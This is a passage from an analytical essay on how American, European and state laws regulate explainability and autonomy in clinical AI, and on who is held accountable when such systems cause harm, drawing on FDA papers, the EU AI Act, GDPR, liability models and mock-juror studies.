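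*Beyond autonomy* argues that autonomy suits high-volume, low-risk tasks, such as reporting normal X-rays, but not complex, high-stakes decisions. It cites a Stanford experiment in which teams of AI agents divided up the steps of a diagnosis. A team made of the best agent for each step was right 67.7% of the time, while a team of weaker agents that worked together better was right 77.4% of the time. This supports keeping tasks narrow, because good results on each step didn't guarantee a good diagnosis, but it doesn't rule out a well-tested team working autonomously.

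Insulin pumps do not fit that rule easily, because a wrong dose can be fatal. They can work safely because the algorithm has strict limits and a sensor shows the effect of each dose soon enough to correct it. A single mistake is therefore less dangerous if somebody can find and reverse it in time.

By that standard, renewing prescriptions is harder than it seems. A patient whose kidneys are slowly failing might get three more months of a drug she should have stopped. She might feel well the whole time and later see a doctor who has never heard of Doctronic. The agreement requires the company to report harm from a renewal only if it learns of the harm.

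## How regulators use explainability and autonomy

Utah had to waive some of its own rules before Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions. Most developers get no waiver and have to follow general laws on medical devices, data protection and professional practice. These laws restrict what a system may do without a clinician more often than they require anyone to explain its output. Explainability matters mainly in the United States, where it helps some software avoid device regulation, and in Europe, where some patients have a right to learn how a decision about them was made.

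### Decision support outside American device law

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals such as heart tracings, or signals from laboratory devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
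- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats someone.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 but, as Mondaq explains, kept independent review as part of the test. This is a weaker explainability requirement than the Explanation View, on which a clinician needs to understand why the model produced each output. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data and methods they used and how it performed in testing. Developers don't have to use an interpretable model or prove that an explanation is faithful.

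A calculator for the pneumonia score CURB-65 would meet all four conditions. The Copenhagen alert would not, because it doesn't show the dispatcher the reasons behind it. The FDA also doubts that professionals have time to review such reasons in an emergency. IDx-DR would fail even if its results were well explained, because it analyses photographs and no clinician interprets them. Explainability therefore can't exempt software that analyses images or works without a clinician.

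The FDA also chooses not to enforce its device rules for some software that doesn't meet every condition for falling outside them. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) distinguishes this enforcement discretion from cases where software isn't legally a device. The January guidance extends the discretion to some software that recommends a single option, provided it is the only clinically appropriate one. The previous version, from 2022, favoured software that offered a list of options, partly because the FDA worried that doctors would simply accept a single answer. The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which the list of five diagnoses did worst, gives some reason to doubt that lists are safer.

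The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the developer intends, not on what clinicians do. The opinion article *FDA loosens AI oversight* (KevinMD, 2026) questions whether doctors under time pressure will click through layers of explanation when an output looks reasonable. Many participants in the Toronto interviews missed the contradiction, which supports this doubt. A developer could test whether clinicians check the output by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject, but the exemption doesn't require this.

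### The FDA's two axes for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The paper suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels on the activity axis:

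- **Non-directive information.** The software gives a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke, for example.
- **Action-directing information.** It tells a patient to seek emergency care.
- **Action under a clinician's supervision.** A program that changes a drug dose while a doctor keeps checking, like Festor and colleagues' level 2, would fit here.
- **Fully autonomous action.** It prescribes antibiotics for strep throat by itself.

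These levels correspond closely to informing, recommending, acting under supervision and acting alone.

The consequence axis runs from limited to severe harm. MedTech Dive contrasts the autonomous prescription for strep throat with software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Both act alone, but a wrong decision to dissolve a clot can cause fatal bleeding. Advice can also be high on this axis. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high. (Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it has a commercial interest in the new framework.)

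The line between information and direction is blurred. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily change this. A chatbot might explain what blood thinners do and, ten messages later, tell the patient to skip tonight's dose. The FDA is therefore considering whether to judge a conversational system by how its conversations are likely to develop.

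Tools that advise people whether to seek care can send too few patients to hospital, which delays treatment. They can also send too many, which causes anxiety, wastes resources and may lead patients to stop believing the warnings.

Explainability has a smaller role in this framework. The FDA asks whether a function is riskier if its users can't judge the output, as may happen with patients or with generalists doing a specialist's work. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this question to the independent-review condition but notes that the two frameworks don't correspond exactly. The FDA is also concerned about software that measures something, because the user may be unable to check the result, as with the heart-rhythm devices in Lyell's middle class.

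It makes sense to consider whether users can check a model's output, as well as how transparent the model is. If an opaque system labels a bone as broken, a specialist can check the X-ray, but a patient may be unable to check even a perfectly faithful explanation of the same result.

### How the FDA might test agents

The FDA is considering testing generative AI systems in roughly the way medical schools and licensing bodies test doctors. A developer would first run the finished product through standard tests, then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical use. The amount of evidence required would depend on the product's risk. According to the paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA would evaluate the "final user-facing device" and not the underlying model alone. This matters for agents because their tools depend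 on the surrounding software.

Innolitics lists ten abilities that the standard tests might cover. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the product's intended scope, expressing appropriate uncertainty and performing equally well for different groups of patients. The one specific to agents covers planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed and stopping for a human check before an irreversible action. Baydili and colleagues give similar advice on where to put the human check.

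None of the ten is specifically about whether a system's stated reasons are faithful, so a product could do well on them even if its written reasons didn't influence its answers. This may be the right priority, since correct answers matter more to patients than accurate accounts of how a model reached them. But if a developer claims that doctors can supervise a product by reading its reasoning, the FDA should ask for evidence that the reasoning is faithful or at least helps doctors find errors.

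The clinical confirmation could take several forms:

- running the product on past patients' data
- running it alongside normal care while hiding its output from the people giving that care
- having actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its decisions in real cases
- carrying out a study that follows patients, possibly with randomisation.

The FDA doesn't suggest that every product would need the last of these. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch if developers monitored their products closely afterwards.

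A separate question in the paper is whether agents need extra tests because they take several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. According to Hall Render, an agent that controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action could count as a device, but one that coordinates care, writes notes or contacts patients may not. This could leave a gap in regulation, because a seemingly administrative agent that wrongly postpones a cancer scan by two months might do as much harm as one that misreads the scan.

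### What legal force the paper has

The FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper it introduces as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper doesn't propose a change of policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to take the actions discussed. Developers must still follow the existing device rules.

Formal guidance could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. It adds that the FDA's new paper doesn't connect the two axes to the existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). A developer can therefore place a product on the grid without knowing what evidence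 the FDA will want.

Lawyers disagree about whether Congress would have to change the law. Lenz thinks the suggestions for development and testing before launch fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring afterward may need new powers. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the approach as a whole would almost certainly require new legislation.

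Reports also conflict on whether any generative AI device has reached the market. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on sale used generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics describes one from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. MedTech Dive and Innolitics may be counting different things, because Innolitics says the UpDoc device talks with the patient but follows a fixed protocol. Under that design, the language model can talk freely but cannot choose the treatment, which limits the system's agency.

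### What organisations told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely. One of the most detailed came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that represents device makers, AI developers and healthcare systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would classify the same product the same way. The Chamber also worries that a small change in how someone describes a product could bring much heavier requirements, which would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk.

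These are fair criticisms. The older autonomy scales already give conflicting ratings to stroke alerts and retinal screeners, and the FDA's grid could produce the same disagreements with more money at stake.

The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that giving a patient something to discuss at her next appointment is much safer than telling her to change her medicine today. That is true, but it doesn't address the FDA's concern that patients may be unable to recognise a wrong output. The lay people in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment had this difficulty. Patient-facing software should probably start with a higher risk rating, which a developer could lower by showing that patients notice its errors or that a professional will check the advice in time.

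*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argue that the companies that make these tools are best placed to evaluate them. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight, and at its annual meeting in June 2026 it adopted policies saying that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. Taken literally, these policies would rule out retinal screening without a doctor, even though the AMA has a billing code for it.

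### Model cards in health records

Much decision-support software reaches American doctors through electronic health records. A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies these record systems. ONC adopted a rule in 2024, effective January 2025, that requires certified products to let users see 31 items of information about each predictive tool the products' developers supply with them. These include the tool's purpose, the uses it isn't suitable for, how the developer tested it and checked it for fairness, and when the developer will update it. People often call this information a "model card".

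That December, the office proposed removing the model-card requirement as part of a deregulation package. The requirement stays in force unless the office finalizes the change, but the proposal shows how weak political support is for mandatory transparency, even when the rules don't require explanations of individual outputs.

A doctor can learn from a model card that the developer never tested a tool on children. That may be more useful than knowing why the tool gave her patient a high risk, which a model card doesn't explain. The information matters most for software exempt from device regulation, because no FDA reviewer has examined it. If ONC removes the disclosure requirement, hospitals can still demand the same details in their contracts, though a small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get them.

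Congress may change how the FDA and ONC divide oversight of healthcare AI. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy that would specify which AI products each agency oversees, with closer scrutiny for riskier tools. The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026.

### Whether the EU AI Act requires explanations

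The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. A medical AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body, as most software in Class IIa or above does. Or it may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as classifying emergency calls or sorting patients in emergency care.

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the hospitals and professionals who use a system, not the patients. The developer must give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The instructions must also describe any ability the system has to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore does not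 explicitly require explanation methods such as heat maps, although people often cite it and Article 14 as doing so.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help, and refers to "available" ones.

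The Act's text therefore doesn't support the claim, because a user can interpret an output without knowing why the model produced it. For example, the instructions for an opaque retinal screener could explain what a positive result means, how often it is wrong and which photographs the software can't read. The Act allows an opaque system with good instructions and effective oversight, though technical standards or court rulings might later require more, especially for a system whose users can't oversee it without an explanation.

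The Act doesn't ban autonomy in medicine either. Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A human on the loop could be enough for some systems. That oversight could be difficult for software like ChestLink, because no radiologist sees the X-rays it reports as normal. The hospital would need another way to find errors, such as having radiologists check a sample of those X-rays.

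Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. These records could help a hospital find out what an agent did, but they don't have to cover every clinical step the way the log in Utah does.

These duties will start later than lawmakers first planned. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
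|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under other EU laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the meantime, medical software must meet European device law. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

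### Which patients can ask for an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

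However, this right covers only systems listed in Annex III. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, which doesn't bring it under Article 86. A patient whose cancer was missed partly because of such software would therefore have no claim to an explanation. Annex III does list systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, so it probably covers the Copenhagen alert. A patient whose ambulance came late because software gave the call a low priority might also have a claim.

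The list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. This might cover some systems for allocating scarce treatment, though it is unclear whether ranking patients for a liver transplant counts as deciding eligibility.

The same distinction affects what hospitals must tell patients. Under Article 26, deployers must inform people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. The article doesn't impose this duty for systems that are high-risk only as medical devices, though national law or a hospital's own policies might still require it to tell patients.

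Even where Article 86 applies, it doesn't clearly require anyone to explain how the software works internally. An emergency service might comply by saying that the software rated the call as low priority based on a transcript, and that the dispatcher followed the rating. This is close to what Ploug and Holm think patients need in order to contest a decision. Patients will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use this right, because it depends on the Act's postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

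### The paradox in European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower for health data, which organisations may use for such decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

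When an organisation makes a decision of this kind, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

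That standard requires some faithfulness, because the account must describe what happened. A hospital could not meet it with fluent reasons that a language model wrote after the decision, unless those reasons determined the decision.

Adding a human reviewer can take away the patient's right to this explanation. Suppose two clinics use the same retinal screener to decide who gets an urgent appointment. At one, the software decides alone, so a patient it turns down can probably ask about its logic. At the other, a nurse looks at each result and makes the final decision. Because that decision is not based solely on automated processing, the patient loses this particular right, even though the software is just as opaque and the nurse may nearly always agree with it.

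European regulators and judges have limited the problem. Under official guidance, token human review doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a nurse who always follows the screener. But the patient would have to find out how the nurse uses the results, which is hard from outside the clinic.

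A patient can at least ask the nurse for reasons, which may be more useful to her than an explanation of how the software works, unless the nurse's only reason is that the software gave a negative result.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap because it covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, but it doesn't apply to most medical devices. A patient whose doctor relied on an opaque diagnostic device may therefore have no right under either law to an explanation of its output. She still has the right to see her medical data and any rights that national law gives her on informed consent.

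California has a similar disclosure rule. Since January 2025, clinics there have had to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. The exemption is reasonable if the professional checks the message carefully, but the law treats a quick glance much the same as a careful review.

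### Limits on particular kinds of care

Some American states restrict AI's autonomy by type of care, regardless of how accurate or explainable the system is. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. A Nevada law passed the same year bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

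Caution about AI therapy is reasonable because a patient in crisis may be the person least able to recognise bad advice, and nobody else may see the conversation. But even if a trial showed that a particular program was safe and helped people who couldn't get a therapist, Illinois's flat ban would prevent them from using it as their therapist until the state changed its law. Utah's approach of allowing a limited pilot under review is more flexible, though it exposes some patients to risks that Illinois avoids.

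States have also limited how health insurers use AI. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make any insurer's decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A similar Texas law, SB 815, requires a suitably qualified human to make any finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The state's insurance department can also audit the algorithms. ExecutiveGov reports that members of the House of Representatives want to bar AI from making such denials nationally.

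Rules aimed at denials leave insurers freer to automate approvals. That makes sense, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated. Restricting only denials would not protect patients from unsafe prescriptions in Utah's prescription renewals, because approving a drug can itself harm the patient.

A human signature may also do little to protect the patient. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed how the article portrayed its process. If the figure is right, a doctor could have signed every denial without properly considering any of the cases. Texas's power to audit insurers is therefore a useful addition, provided the auditors check how long reviewers spend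 on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

### How the rules compare at each level of autonomy

The table simplifies the rules, and a system's exact status depends on its intended use.

| Level of autonomy | US device law | EU AI Act | GDPR | State limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | exempt if it meets all four conditions, including independent review | instructions and oversight if high-risk | Article 22 usually doesn't apply | few |
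| Recommends an action | the same exemption; the FDA paper would rate directive advice as riskier | the same duties | Article 22 may apply if the clinician draws strongly on the output | a therapist must approve AI treatment plans in Illinois |
| Acts under clinician supervision | normally a device if it takes clinical action | the supervisor must be able to override and stop it | depends on how much the supervisor really decides | a qualified human must make insurers' denials in Texas and California |
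| Acts alone | a device if its purpose is medical; the paper puts it at the top of the activity axis | oversight must suit the greater autonomy | needs explicit consent or a specific law, and patients can ask about the logic | no AI therapy in Illinois; no automated denials in Texas or California |

American device law rewards explainability most when a system has little autonomy, because clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation only if they see it before anyone acts. The GDPR, by contrast, gives patients their strongest claim to an explanation when no human makes the decision. Both approaches are reasonable, since clinicians need reasons before acting on advice and patients need them when there is no clinician to ask. But neither covers patients whose doctor nominally reviews an opaque system's output and nearly always accepts it.

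The laws also give developers and hospitals a reason to add a reviewer whether or not doing so makes patients safer. A clinician's signature makes a therapy plan legal in Illinois and a denial legal in Texas, and it may free a European clinic from having to explain its software's logic. None of these rules requires the reviewer to show that she can catch the system's mistakes. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists, all of whom would have counted as qualified human reviewers, often followed wrong suggestions.

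## Who is accountable when clinical AI causes harm

A clinician who signs off an AI system's output becomes the obvious person to blame if the output is wrong. But "accountability" has several meanings, and she may be accountable in one sense but not in another.

In the strict sense, accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct and face consequences for it. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg et al., 2025) takes this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes a relationship between an actor and a forum that can question and judge the actor. For a radiologist, the forum might be her hospital or a licensing board. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame, which usually requires that the person had some control over what happened and knew enough to act differently. Legal liability is a duty to compensate the injured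 person or face another legal penalty.

Mishra's Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, mentions New Zealand and Sweden, where injured patients can get compensation without proving that anyone was negligent. A patient there might receive money for an accident that was nobody's fault and still want the hospital to explain it.

### One missed bleed at four levels of autonomy

Suppose a 62-year-old woman falls, hits her head and has a CT scan at two in the morning. The scan shows a small bleed in her brain, but the hospital's software doesn't detect it. She goes home, and the bleed grows and causes permanent brain damage.

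A patient harmed by clinical AI could sue for negligence. She would generally have to show that someone who owed her a duty of care fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional, and that this harmed her. English courts usually apply the Bolam test, under which doctors aren't negligent if a responsible body of doctors in their field would accept what they did. The patient could also bring a product liability claim against the software's developer. She would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the developer was careless.

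If the software only informs, it marks suspicious areas and a radiologist reads the whole scan. If both miss a bleed, the claim would probably be against the radiologist or the hospital that employs her, because she had the image in front of her and wrote the report. She wouldn't necessarily lose, because careful radiologists also miss things. But *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to excuse a miss once someone has shown them the abnormality. The developer knew how often its software misses small bleeds, but a product liability claim against it is weaker because it told radiologists to read every scan themselves.

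Now suppose an emergency doctor follows the software's recommendation to send the patient home when no radiologist is on duty until morning. She can examine the patient, but she may not be trained to find a small bleed on a CT scan, and the hospital knew this when it gave her the software. Her best defence is that other careful emergency doctors would have relied on a well-tested tool. That defence would fail if the patient was vomiting and increasingly drowsy, because a doctor should recognise those warning signs without software. The hospital should answer for leaving her no way to check the scan, and the developer is more exposed to liability if it sold the tool for use without a radiologist.

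At the next level, the software sends out each normal report automatically unless a supervising radiologist stops it within ten minutes. If 40 scans arrive every hour, she has at most 90 seconds for each. She has the authority to stop any report, but she can't read most of the scans properly in that time. The hospital chose the workload and the developer designed the automatic release, so both had more control over this mistake than she did. A court might still examine her conduct first, because her job was to stop wrong reports.

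If the software issues normal reports on its own, no radiologist sees those scans. The developer chose how certain the software must be before it calls a scan normal, and should know from testing how often it is wrong. The hospital chose the system and decided which patients' scans to send to it. The emergency doctor could have caught a mistake only by noticing that the patient seemed too ill for a normal scan, so the patient would probably claim against the developer and the hospital. Festor and colleagues place the burden of responsibility on the AI at this level, but software can't pay compensation or appear before a licensing board, so an organisation has to bear that burden.

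An AI system may miss a bleed even though the developer built it well and the hospital used it correctly. Philosophers call cases like this, where nobody is at fault for the harm, a responsibility gap. Mishra argues that giving up a system that is better for patients overall just to have someone to blame would be backwards, and suggests no-fault compensation as one way to help those it injures. The argument is convincing if nobody was at fault, but a patient can't know that until the developer and the hospital show what they knew.

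### Blame for an output nobody had time to check

The radiologist with 90 seconds per scan is in the most unfair position, because many people would still expect her to answer for the mistake. Most respondents in the Romanian survey held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when AI causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

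The law doesn't have to treat her this way. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026), American and German courts increasingly ask what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. A court could accept that no competent radiologist would have found the bleed in 90 seconds. The patient would then need to claim against the hospital for setting that pace.

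Hospitals get too little attention in this debate. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers and found significant gaps in how they deal with organisations' responsibility. Yet the hospital usually decides how many outputs a clinician must review and how quickly. If the pace it sets is too fast for anyone to check the outputs, the hospital should be accountable for the errors that get through.

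Adding an explanation could make the radiologist's position worse. She would have to read it within the same 90 seconds, and the patient's lawyer could later argue that it had given her everything she needed to catch the mistake.

### What explanations contribute, and what courts may need more

Still, an explanation could help the patient prove her claim. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues that opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error and who was negligent. If a faithful explanation showed that the software had ignored part of the scan, the patient would have evidence of a defect. The explanation would also help engineers work out whether the error came from the model or from the image it received.

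An explanation can also give a doctor grounds for her decision. Suppose the software flags a bleed and shows that it relied on a bright spot. The radiologist recognises the spot as a harmless calcium deposit that also appears on last year's scan. If she rejects the flag and is wrong, she can at least show she had a good reason.

Mishra objects that opacity is a problem for accountability only if the standard of care requires doctors to know the model's reasoning, and that the profession could adopt a different standard. Expert witnesses could assess whether a doctor relied on the output as much as the model's track record justified, as they might with a laboratory test.

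Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a bleed before seeing the software's result. The software detects 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one. Among 1,000 such patients, it would flag 90 of the 100 with a bleed and 90 of the 900 without one, so a flagged patient has a 50% chance of having a bleed. A doctor who sent that patient home without another look would be hard to defend, and nobody would need to know why the software flagged the scan to judge that decision.

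The calculation works only if those error rates apply to patients like this one and the software's mistakes are independent of whatever led the doctor to her 10% estimate. Mishra accepts that the new standard would have to produce outcomes at least comparable to those of ordinary medical reasoning, which only studies can show.

The objection seems right for most disputes. In the case of the missed bleed, a court would want to know how often the software misses small bleeds, which version was running, what image it received, and who saw the result and for how long. The court could learn this from validation data and logs, but not from a heat map. A heat map could even mislead a jury, because a faint patch of colour over the bleed would make the miss look inexcusable, although the software may put similar patches on hundreds of normal scans.

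But logs and validation data would not have revealed the pneumonia model's fault with asthma patients. A patient sent home because of such a model's prediction would need an expert to examine what the model had learned.

None of this evidence shows whether the mistake changed the patient's outcome. Suppose she had a 40% chance of full recovery with prompt treatment and 15% without it. She would probably not have recovered fully either way, so she might lose her case if the law requires her to show that the mistake probably caused her injury. France, Italy and many American states allow compensation for the lost chance itself.

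### A model of how liability affects doctors

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) use game theory in *Explainability matters* to study how liability would affect a doctor who wants to avoid paying damages. They compare an "Oracle", which gives an answer without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its answer as well as a doctor could. The table shows what they assume about the doctor's liability with an Oracle.

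| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | none | shared with the developer, or none |
| Doctor rejects it | full | none |

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, *L* the cost of full liability, and *s* the share of *L* the doctor pays if she follows a wrong answer. Following the AI then costs her (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L* on average, and rejecting it costs her *p* × *L*. Following it costs her less when *p* is greater than *s* / (1 + *s*), which means the AI has to be right more than a third of the time if she would pay half of *L*, and only more than half the time even if she would pay all of it.

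Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and damages for a wrong decision are €100,000. If a doctor pays half the damages when she follows wrong advice and all of them when she rejects correct advice, following the AI costs her €10,000 on average and rejecting it costs her €80,000. Wei and colleagues therefore worry that following an Oracle could become a new kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves instead of using their judgement.

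With the AI Colleague, they assume that the doctor is fully liable for any mistake, because the explanation let her judge the answer. She can either always agree, at an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, or assess each answer herself. How well she does this depends on her diligence *k* and the system's explainability *E*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues assume that she catches a share *k* × *p* × *E* of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects a share (1 − *k*) × (1 − *p* × *E*) of its right answers. Assessing each answer then costs her less if

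*k* > (1 − *pE*) / ((1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*)

If the AI is right 70% of the time, independent judgement is worthwhile for a doctor only if her diligence exceeds 0.5 when the explanation is perfect, or about 0.81 when explanation quality, *E*, is 0.5. Better explanations therefore make independent judgement worthwhile for more doctors.

This result depends heavily on formulas that nobody has tested empirically. They imply that a doctor without an explanation catches none of the AI's errors, but in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw only GPT-4's diagnosis rejected most of its wrong ones. They also imply that more explanation always helps, but lay people in the skin experiment followed wrong advice more often when they read the written text. The Oracle calculation has a similar flaw because it uses the AI's overall accuracy even when the doctor has strong evidence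 that the AI is wrong about this patient.

The legal assumptions are more plausible, but they are predictions, not settled law. If they are right, developers benefit from adding explanations because the explanations shift liability to the doctor. Wei and colleagues make an exception for unfaithful explanations, where the developer could be solely liable for the harm if a diligent doctor couldn't have noticed the problem. This would give developers a good reason to test faithfulness. Courts should also ask whether the doctor had time to use the explanation. Otherwise, developers could avoid liability by adding heat maps that a doctor can't read in 90 seconds.

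### What mock jurors decide

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with AI is legally risky. In one, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants read about radiologists sued for missing an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI had found the abnormality. According to Penn State's *how ai integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, they were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had agreed with the radiologist, or if they learned the AI's error rates.

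The effect of the error rates supports Mishra's objection. A juror who knows that most of a system's flags are false alarms can see why a careful radiologist might reject one. The radiologist can use validation data to show how often the flags are wrong, even if the system is completely opaque.

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist called the scan normal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with the AI's result. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants sided with the patient after the single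 read and 53% after the double read.

The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the jurors were probably rewarding the radiologist for seeming more careful. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that double reading takes longer but should reduce liability. A hospital might therefore pay for a second look mainly to impress juries, though the record of the radiologist's first reading may still make the second look worthwhile.

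The evidence on treatment decisions is more mixed. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,000 American adults, which Tacconelli and colleagues repeated and extended to Germany. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale of 1 to 7.

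| What the doctor did | 1,202 American lay people | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.16 | about 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was non-standard, their ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. This matters in Germany because judges there rely heavily on physicians as court-appointed experts. The finding also suggests that a doctor wouldn't be safer following an AI's unusual advice than giving ordinary treatment, which the Oracle model doesn't allow for. (The article prints the German physicians'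 third rating as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

These studies measure opinions about short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the evidence. The German physicians were volunteers from four academic hospitals. The experiments also didn't vary whether the AI explained its answer, so they can't test Wei and colleagues' prediction that an explanation makes a doctor more liable.

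### Sharing accountability

Bagave and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for one person to answer for an AI-assisted decision. In their framework, patients entrust their care to a whole chain of people who collect data, build models and treat patients. Each organisation in the chain answers to a different authority, and nobody oversees all of it, which makes it easy to find a scapegoat. They divide accountability into three tiers:

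- **Product.** Each group answers for the quality of what it supplies, such as the data, the model or the treatment plan.
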